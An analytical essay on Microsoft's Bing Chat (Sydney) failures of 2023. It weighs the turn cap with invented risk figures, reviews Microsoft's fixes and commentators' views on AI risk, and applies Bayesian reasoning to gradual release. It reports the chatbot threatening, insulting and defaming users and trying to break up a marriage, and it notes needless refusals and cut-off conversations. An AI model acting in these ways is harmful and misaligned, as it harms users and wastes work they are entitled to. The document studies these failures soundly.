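If every turn has a 0.1 percent chance of producing a hostile reply, a user who takes 30 turns has about a 3 percent chance of getting at least one (1 − 0.999³⁰). Splitting those turns into six short sessions doesn't change the result, because the user still takes 30 turns at the same risk.

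Now suppose the chance of failure is 0.01 percent on each of the first 15 turns of a session and 1 percent on every turn after that. This roughly matches Microsoft's description of the trouble as occurring in sessions of 15 or more questions. The chance of failure in one 30-turn session is then 1 − (0.9999¹⁵ × 0.99¹⁵), or about 14 percent. If the same 30 turns are split into six sessions of five, the chance falls to about 0.3 percent.

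The risk could also be highest at the start, for instance if people tend to open by asking the chatbot about itself and it then reads articles about its own misbehavior. If the chance of failure is 0.5 percent on the first turn and 0.01 percent on each later turn, six short sessions are about four times as risky as one long one, because the user has six first turns instead of one.

| Invented chance of a hostile reply | At least one in a session of 30 | At least one in six sessions of 5 |
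|---|---|---|
| 0.1% on every turn | 3% | 3% |
| 0.01% for the first 15 turns, then 1% | 14% | 0.3% |
| 0.5% on the first turn, then 0.01% | 0.8% | 3.2% |

A cap on conversation length prevents hostile replies only to the extent that the risk of them rises during a session. It can also cut short a quarrel that has already begun, sparing the user further insults.

The published conversations and the experiments on other models both suggest a mixture of these patterns. Of the seven hostile conversations from February, a five-turn limit would have prevented two, Roose's and the *Avatar* dispute. It would not have prevented two others, von Hagen's and mirobin's, and its effect on the remaining three is uncertain because their turn counts are vague or unknown.

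### What the cap had in its favor

Microsoft could limit the number of turns in a conversation without knowing why the chatbot became hostile to users, which nobody had established by mid-February. Retraining the model based on a guess about the cause could have taken weeks and made something else worse. The limit took effect at once, and Microsoft could easily lift it. The other quick option was to shut down the preview, as Microsoft had shut down Tay.

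The cap also suited Bing's use as a search engine. Microsoft had found that the "vast majority" of testers got their answers within five turns. On 26 February, Yusuf Mehdi added in a tweet reproduced by Search Engine Roundtable (2023) that most people were using the chatbot for search rather than chat. His statement is weaker support than it looks, because the cap had already been limiting the length of chats for nine days.

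Willison (2023) reported in *Thoughts and impressions of AI-assisted search from Bing* that Microsoft soon stopped counting searches made through the ordinary search page against the daily limit. He got access only after the restrictions came in, but still found the product "really good" and much more interesting than ChatGPT, because it could run searches and build an answer from the results, which the cap did not prevent.

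The engineers also seem to have used the time that the cap gave them. On 18 February, one day after Microsoft imposed it, Mikhail Parakhin announced a "major improvement" for the 23rd. According to OnMSFT's *Major quality improvement coming to the new Bing this week* (2023), he was most excited about tags that marked who had said what and a larger context size, which would let the model take in more text at once. The tags were fully in place by the 24th. When a user asked whether the limits would then rise, he replied that this "stands to reason" if the chatbot was less confused in long conversations.

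Microsoft never presented the cap as permanent. Its announcement mentioned expanding the limits, and four days later, in a post quoted by Windows Central's *Microsoft raises chat limits on Bing, plans to increase cap even further*, the company wrote, "We intend to bring back longer chats". A temporary cap is hard to fault, provided that something better replaces it.

### What the cap concealed

Microsoft's defense of the preview is also a good argument against the cap. If Microsoft let the public in to find long, intricate sessions that internal testing would miss, the cap cut off its main source of evidence about the failure. After 17 February no ordinary user could show Microsoft what happened at turn 27, so complaints about it were bound to fall whether or not the model had improved.

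The cap applied only to the public. Once Microsoft knew what to look for, its staff could still hold long conversations themselves, or have a program play the user, as the company already did when testing for harmful content. But Microsoft published no results from long test conversations, so the possibility of such testing offers little reassurance.

The cap also didn't change the model. In a 2023 interview with The Verge, quoted in Gizmodo's *Back From the Dead?*, Kevin Scott recalled that people had set up a "Save Sydney" forum on Reddit because they were irritated that Microsoft had "dialed it down". He hoped to let users write a small part of the system prompt, so that anyone who wanted Sydney back could ask for it. This doesn't prove that the old tendency was still there, because a retrained model could also play the part on request. But Scott also distinguished "bright lines", which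 a company must test for before release, from behavior that upsets some people and not others. Treating behavior as a matter of taste is reasonable for emojis and sulking but not for threats, and Scott's distinction suggests that Microsoft did not regard the whole character as a defect to remove.

The cap hindered users mainly on work that needed many steps, such as programming. The other restrictions seem to have hindered them more. Microsoft released a new system prompt, v96, at the end of February, and gHacks' *Don't like Bing Chat's response?* reported Parakhin's promise that the chatbot would less often refuse to reply "for no apparent reason". The chatbot still refused to discuss feelings.

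Version 98 followed on 5 April. Neowin's *Microsoft rolling out Bing Chat v98 with less refusals, and reduced disengagement* (2023) described two stages. The first was meant to reduce refusals to create things such as code, and the second to reduce "disengagements", in which the chatbot ended the conversation. OnMSFT (2023) reported that Parakhin tweeted on 25 April that the team had cut the most egregious kind of disengagement more than threefold, though he gave no starting rate. So Microsoft was still repairing side effects more than nine weeks after the February restrictions, even though it had tripled the number of turns allowed in a session well before then.

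### The relaxation to 30 turns as a natural experiment

Microsoft raised the limit step by step to 30 turns for practical reasons, but this also created something like a natural experiment, since outsiders could compare what happened before and after. Mehdi came close to describing it that way himself when he tweeted, about the rise to ten turns, that progress was "giving us confidence to expand the testing" (quoted in Digital Trends, 2023).

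Most of the increases in the turn limit were a weak test of Microsoft's diagnosis. Under the invented rates that jump after turn 15, a person who takes 30 turns has a 0.3 percent chance of a hostile reply if sessions are limited to 15 turns or fewer, about 5 percent if the limit is 20, and 14 percent if it is 30. Only the increases of late March and June would have made hostile replies much more likely.

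How visible it would have been depends on how many conversations lasted that long. If 1 percent of a million conversations had reached 30 turns, the same rates would have produced about 1,400 conversations with a hostile reply, and some would surely have appeared on Reddit. If only one in 10,000 had reached 30 turns, about 14 would have contained a hostile reply. Parakhin's remark that "nobody hits 30" suggests the smaller number. He added that he never got close even when using the chatbot to research papers, in the tweet reproduced by Search Engine Roundtable (2023).

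The shorter conversations are more informative. From 8 March, users had enough turns to repeat the whole *Avatar* quarrel, and no comparable dispute made the news that spring. Outbursts in the first turn or two also became rare after 17 February, although the cap had never prevented them. Something other than the cap was therefore doing much of the work, probably from the first weekend, and went on doing it as the cap loosened. There are several candidates:

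- the tags and the larger context size, which should have made the model less likely to lose track of the speakers
- new system prompts, including v96, which changed the chatbot's tone of voice
- the apparent rules against discussing itself and continuing an argument
- stricter filters on messages and replies
- further training, which Parakhin hinted at on 1 March and which could have drawn on the findings of Microsoft's red teams
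- a change in how people used the chatbot, as the novelty wore off and fewer of them tried to provoke it

Outsiders can't separate the effect of the cap from the effects of Microsoft's other changes because too many were made at about the same time. Popular Science reported that the ban on discussing Bing itself began on the same day as the cap. Between 21 February and 4 March, Microsoft raised the session limit twice, finished introducing the tags, released v96 and added the three tones. Microsoft wrote in its release note that it was also making "daily incremental improvements", most of which it never described.

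The timing of the increases also makes the cap's effect hard to judge, because Microsoft raised the limit when it believed the chatbot had improved. If the failure did not return after an increase, the cap may still have been necessary earlier, and the chatbot's later behavior alone cannot show which change corrected the failure. Separating the causes would have required changing one thing at a time and sending each version the same messages. Microsoft had the means to do that but published no such comparison.

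### Whether Microsoft found the cause

Microsoft's public explanation was only that the chatbot became confused in long sessions and copied the user's tone. Parakhin's comments go further, but they changed over the years. In February 2023, according to OnMSFT, he wrote that the chatbot had no "self" and that Microsoft "didn't imbue it with a backstory", so earlier text in the conversation could easily lead it astray. On his account, the problem was partly that the model had no defined character.

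By 2026 he was chief technology officer of the e-commerce company Shopify. In a podcast interview, Latent Space's *Shopify's AI Phase Transition*, he described Sydney's character as partly designed. He said it "wasn't by accident" and that his team had put great effort into "personality shaping". He said they had learned from his earlier work on Alice, a digital assistant from the Russian company Yandex, that a chatbot should be polite but "a little bit on edge", because "that draws people in".

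The two accounts are compatible, since a team can give a chatbot a manner without giving it a life story. A chatbot with an edgy manner and no settled idea of who it is might well be easy to push into a quarrel. But Parakhin did not say that the shaping caused the threats, and he was telling the anecdote three years later, with evident fondness. He also did not say whether the edgy manner came from the instructions, sample conversations or training. If it came from the instructions, Microsoft could have removed it by rewriting them, and the new tone of voice in v96 may have done that.

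He also told Latent Space that people in India complained of "gaslighting", or being told falsehoods until they doubted themselves, when Sydney still ran on the older model built with Nvidia. Those complaints sound much like the *Avatar* dispute. His account is hard to reconcile with his 2023 claim of "literally zero negative feedback of this type", unless he learned of the complaints later. He may have been referring to Deepa Gupta's thread, which would mean that Gupta was using the older model after all, but he gave no dates. If two unrelated models behaved this way, part of the cause was probably something Microsoft added to both.

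### How far each measure went

| Measure | As containment | As corrective action |
|---|---|---|
| Cap on turns | Good for quarrels that built up slowly, poor for those that began at once | No |
| Changes to the instructions, with the tags | Strong | Probably in part |
| Filter | Useful but leaky | No |
| Model replacement | Ended the old model's failures | Possible, but not enough by itself |

The judgment on the cap is the least likely of the four to be wrong. Clearing a conversation removes the text that feeds a quarrel, so it addresses a real cause within that session. But the next session starts with the same model and the same instructions, so the same argument can build up again. The cap was a good emergency measure, and most objections to it are weak if Microsoft was testing long conversations in private.

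The changes to the instructions are harder to judge because they included two kinds of remedy. A rule that makes the chatbot leave when a user disagrees only contains the failure, since it doesn't correct the error behind the disagreement. Taking out an edgy tone, or adding tags that mark which words belong to the user, could remove a cause of the hostility. The evidence is better for the tags, because they targeted a cause that Microsoft had named. Without a published test, the evidence supports only the conclusion that the changes probably corrected the failure in part.

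The filter acted only on the model's replies and on user messages the model was about to answer. It sometimes acted only after the user had read the reply, so it did not stop every insult. Even a filter that blocked every insult in time would not have improved the model itself.

Of these measures, only replacing or retraining the model could have changed its tendency to turn hostile, rather than the circumstances that brought it out. Microsoft eventually retired its older GPT-4, apparently to simplify a menu. But a new model fixes the problem only if somebody trains and tests it to stay calm, and if the instructions around it don't recreate the old character. The complaints from India about a model that OpenAI had not built are a reason to doubt that changing the model would have been enough.

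## What commentators have taken the case to show about AI risk

Commentators who drew opposite lessons from Bing Chat mostly agreed on what had happened. Some stressed that Microsoft learned of the chatbot's hostility and reacted within days, while others stressed that Microsoft had released such a chatbot at all.

### A small preview that did its job

In February 2023, Sam Altman tweeted in favour of showing people imperfect tools early. In the tweets Search Engine Land quoted, he said the time to practise was now because he thought current tools were not very scary but "potentially scary ones" might not be far off. The quoted tweets don't mention Bing, but *Unnerving interactions with ChatGPT and the new Bing* (Mollman, 2023) reported that Microsoft and OpenAI described feedback like Kevin Roose's as one reason for sharing the technology with the public.

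Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, defended Bing under oath on 12 September 2023. In the Senate Judiciary Committee's transcript, *Oversight of A.I* (2025), Senator Josh Hawley urged him to raise the chatbot's minimum age, which both men believed was 13, and brought up its attempt to break up Roose's marriage. Smith replied that the technology had reached only 20,000 people when a journalist spent two hours trying to break it. He said Microsoft "didn't envision that use" and had fixed the problem the next day. He thought the difference from social media was that Microsoft had the capacity and the will to "fix things in hours and days".

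The preview was limited, but Smith's figure of 20,000 users implies that hostile conversations were more common than Yusuf Mehdi suggested. Two weeks after Roose's conversation, Mehdi played down the hostility as a handful of cases among a million testers. Both user counts could be right, because Microsoft was letting people in quickly. But nearly all the famous cases date from the days when, by Smith's count, the chatbot had few users. Seven known cases among a million people is about one in 143,000. Among 20,000, it is about one in 2,900, and that counts only published conversations.

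The claim that the harm was slight is easier to accept. Some users were shaken, but nobody has published evidence of a serious injury. Zvi Mowshowitz thought the release was reckless, but he still called such systems "Mostly Harmless" in *AI #1* and expected that Microsoft could simply shut Bing Chat down if it became dangerous.

Microsoft also reacted fairly quickly, though not as quickly as Smith made it sound. According to Mollman, Kevin Scott had told Roose before the article appeared that Microsoft might experiment with limiting conversation lengths. The company was therefore already considering its main remedy.

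Other companies seem to have learned from the episode, mainly to avoid eccentric characters. A year later, in The New York Times' *What happened next when a chatbot told me to leave my wife*, Roose found nothing "even remotely close" to the original Bing in public use. He also described pranksters who got a car dealership's chatbot to offer them new SUVs for a dollar.

Smith promised at the hearing that if Roose tried the same thing again, "it will not happen". No one has reported another declaration of love like the one Roose received. But less than six months after the hearing, Fortune (2024) likened Copilot's hostile replies to Sydney's.

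Hawley objected, telling Smith, "I don't want 13-year-olds to be your guinea pig." Smith agreed that nobody of any age should be one but insisted that technology "does require real users". These positions are compatible only if users know they are testing something and its failures are mild. Bing's February testers had at least signed up for a preview.

### A rushed release and a warning

Mowshowitz blamed haste, quoting Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, as "most excited about starting a new race". He thought the most likely explanation was Gwern's, that management had set a hard deadline to beat Google. Gwern inferred the deadline and no published document confirms it, but the dates suggest there was one. In November Microsoft thought the technology was not ready, in December ChatGPT became a sensation, and Bing Chat opened the day after Google announced Bard. Competition very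 probably brought the launch forward, though by how much is unknown.

He also attributed the restrictions to a "torrent of bad publicity". The best evidence for this is that the cap came a day after Roose's article, whereas Deepa Gupta's complaint from India drew no publicity and led to no known change. The two cases differ in other ways, however, including the number of users and perhaps the model. Scott had also mentioned the idea of a cap before the article appeared, although to a reporter who was about to publish, so publicity probably decided the timing of the cap.

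This doesn't refute Altman's argument, since public exposure is one way release is supposed to reveal faults. But if companies act mainly in response to press coverage, they will mainly correct the faults that newspapers want to cover.

Mowshowitz hoped investors would punish companies for releasing untested systems, but they barely punished Microsoft. Its shares fell about 5 percent, from a high of $272 on 14 February to $258 on the 17th, and were still up 11 percent for the month. Google's shares had fallen about 10 percent after a demonstration of Bard that, by his account, contained fewer mistakes than Microsoft's demonstration.

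Some critics wanted stricter rules for releasing AI. Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who studies the harms of AI, told CBS News that a drug company must run clinical trials and disclose side effects before it sells a drug, but AI companies face no such requirement. Smith said on the same programme that Microsoft had not introduced Bing Chat too soon.

Stuart Russell, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, argued in testimony to the Senate in July 2023 (Russell, 2023, *Written Testimony of Stuart Russell*) that a provider should have to show that its system meets safety criteria before releasing it, as the makers of aircraft, medicines and sandwiches do. He also argued that a system should leave the market immediately if it behaved unacceptably, for example by defaming real people. Bing Chat had claimed to have evidence linking the reporter Matt O'Brien to a murder,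 so under Russell's rule Microsoft might well have had to withdraw it. Microsoft instead limited conversations to five turns, which Russell called a "panicked response".

Russell's proposal would have required Microsoft to show that its chatbot stayed calm in an argument before users tested it. But this works only if someone thinks to include that criterion, and Microsoft's own tests had looked for other harms. The two camps also disagreed less than they seemed to. At the September hearing, Smith called government licences "indispensable in certain high-risk scenarios", and a licensed company could still release its system in steps.

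Russell's explanation of the behavior is more doubtful. He suggested that a model trained to imitate people may absorb the goals they have when they write, such as winning an argument or persuading someone to marry them, and that a conversation can activate one of them. He thought Roose's conversation had activated the "marry me" goal. But a model that was merely continuing a love scene would also have kept returning to love, so it is hard to tell from the transcript which explanation is right. The search for rakes, which interrupted the declarations, fits the simpler explanation, that the model was continuing a love scene, slightly better.

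Connor Leahy, head of the London AI safety company Conjecture, told TIME, "Sydney is a warning shot." He argued that training like RLHF only puts a smiling mask on an alien system, and that an unexpected prompt can knock the mask off. More powerful systems, he said, would be no less alien and would keep coming because companies were racing to build them. He expected systems of this type to become "existentially dangerous".

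Later experiments on other models partly support the image of the mask, because training held those models only loosely to their assistant character. But Bing Chat's jealousy, wounded pride and threats were not very alien, since all three are common in human writing. OpenAI's own GPT-4 also kept to its assistant character better, so how well a model does this seems to depend on the developer's work. Leahy's forecast that such systems would grow more capable has held up better, though Bing Chat alone could not have established that trend. OpenAI's agents have since broken into several companies' systems.

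### Karnofsky's "yes and no"

In *What does Bing Chat tell us about AI risk?*, Holden Karnofsky asked whether the hostile replies were early signs of the dangers he had been writing about on his blog, Cold Takes. He answered "yes and no".

Karnofsky answered "no" because of how he thought Microsoft had built the chatbot. He worried mainly about AI that develops its own goals through ambitious trial-and-error training, and he thought Bing Chat had probably had little of that. It was more likely "acting out a kind of story it's seen before", though he noted that this could be dangerous too. He agreed with Gwern's guess that it had received less politeness training than ChatGPT, which might be easy to fix. He saw no risk of a global catastrophe from Bing Chat itself.

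His "yes" was about the developers. A company trains a model on an enormous amount of text and then has to find out whether the result is polite or hostile, and why. "You just don't know what you just made," he wrote. He was disturbed that nobody could clearly explain Bing Chat's behavior, because the same market pressure could one day lead a company to rush a far more powerful system to customers.

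Karnofsky had no access to Bing Chat and relied on tweets and articles, but his assessment has held up. The story-like explanation fits most of the later evidence, and the chatbot did become less strange, as he predicted. Microsoft has still not published a full account of the cause. But his "yes" conflates two kinds of ignorance. Nobody could have found the hostility by inspecting the model's billions of parameters, but a tester could have found some of it by arguing with the chatbot about a film. More thorough testing before release would have taken much less work than figuring out how the model functions inside.

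In a LessWrong discussion quoted in *AI #1*, John Wentworth doubted that most of the examples showed misalignment. He argued that a model that writes about killing someone isn't necessarily planning anything, because its words need not correspond to what is going on inside it. For him, real misalignment would be text that caused harm, or that the model had shaped to cause harm, such as a message that drove a person to suicide.

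Both Karnofsky and Mowshowitz worried about what would happen after the fix. Karnofsky warned that changing an AI's behavior is easy but may give "false reassurance". Mowshowitz had long feared that AI systems would seem fine until they were too powerful to stop, so he saw some hope in a chatbot that frightened people while it was still weak. But he thought companies might respond with precautions that only kept people from noticing later warning signs. The ban on discussing feelings closely fits that description because it hid a symptom, whereas the tags that marked who had said what addressed a likely cause.

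### Why this failure was so easy to see

Bing Chat's hostility was plain from the text on the user's screen, so nobody had to inspect the model or compare thousands of replies to find it.

Sydney's hostile messages were also offensive to the person reading them. According to GBH (2023), the chatbot called O'Brien ugly, short, overweight and unathletic, and the extreme hostility floored him even though he knew the chatbot had no feelings. Someone who receives such a message knows at once that something is wrong and has a reason to complain, whereas a wrong answer in a pleasant tone doesn't alert the reader in this way.

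News of the failure spread quickly because a screenshot of a sentence or two was enough to show it. Journalists encountered it themselves or heard about it from people who had. Pringle reported the story two days before Roose. Journalists can tell their readers about a failure, and company press offices usually answer their questions.

This last advantage seems to have mattered a lot. The replies Gupta posted in her complaint were just as insulting and easy to quote, but they drew no press coverage for three months.

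Less conspicuous faults in the same product got less attention than the chatbot's declarations of love. Mowshowitz cited a check of Bing Chat's answers about major news stories, which found inaccurate information in 7 of 15, a high rate for a search engine.

Gradual harm is even harder to notice. In September 2025, parents whose children had died by suicide or harmed themselves after talking to AI chatbots testified in Congress, as Axios' *Grieving parents press Congress to act on AI chatbots* (2025) reported. Senator Josh Hawley chaired the hearing, two years after his exchange with Smith. One mother, testifying as Jane Doe, said that her son had been happy before he downloaded Character.AI, an app for talking to invented characters, and that he changed within months. *Chairman Hawley Exposes AI Chatbots for Harming Children* (2025), published by Hawley's office, quotes her as saying that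 the app store listing had called the app "fun and safe".

A case like this may include no single message that looks scandalous. The conversations are private, and a child who is attached to a chatbot is unlikely to report it. These were other companies' products, and the parents' testimony doesn't by itself establish the cause. But if the parents are right, the harm is much closer to Wentworth's idea of real misalignment than anything Bing Chat is known to have written.

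### How far one case should move a doubter

Suppose someone thinks that gradual release probably exposes obvious failures but misses hidden and slow ones. She sees a 20 percent chance that it instead exposes most failures of every kind. Then she learns that users exposed Bing Chat's hostility and that Microsoft acted within ten days of launch.

If the hopeful view is right, the probability of this outcome was, say, 95 percent. If the doubter is right, it was still, say, 90 percent, because the failure was conspicuous. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, then raises the probability of the hopeful view from 20 percent to (0.2 × 0.95) / (0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.9), or about 21 percent, so she should hardly change her mind.

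More cases like Bing Chat would not do much to show whether people usually catch AI failures. People can cite only the failures that somebody noticed, so every case on the list would be a caught failure even if many others had been missed.

A defender of gradual release can reply that the case was still a real test, even if it was an easy one. Microsoft could have failed it by denying the problem, blaming its users and leaving the chatbot as it was. Some people expected companies to behave like that, and the case should count against their view.

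The table adds this gloomier view to the other two, with invented starting probabilities. It assumes a 95 percent chance of a reaction like Microsoft's on the hopeful view, 90 percent on the doubter's and 30 percent on the gloomy one. The last column also accounts for the overlooked complaint from India, assuming the chance of missing such a complaint was 30, 60 and 80 percent respectively.

| View of gradual release | At the start | After Microsoft's reaction | After the missed complaint too |
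|---|---|---|---|
| It exposes most failures, including hidden ones | 20% | 26% | 14% |
| It exposes only conspicuous failures | 50% | 62% | 68% |
| Companies leave even conspicuous failures alone | 30% | 12% | 18% |

Microsoft's reaction is strong evidence against the gloomy view. It makes the hopeful view slightly more likely, but only because the gloomy view becomes much less likely, and it barely favors the hopeful view over the doubter's. Once the missed complaint is also considered, the hopeful view is less likely than it was at the start.

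That last step is the most open to dispute. An optimist could say that the Indian trial was too small and quiet to be a fair test, and that the public release succeeded where the trial had failed. This is a reasonable defence, but even if it is right, finding a blatant fault still took a large crowd and the press. Optimists would have much stronger evidence if ordinary use had exposed a fault that didn't insult anyone, such as a chatbot slowly making its users more isolated, before it did much harm.
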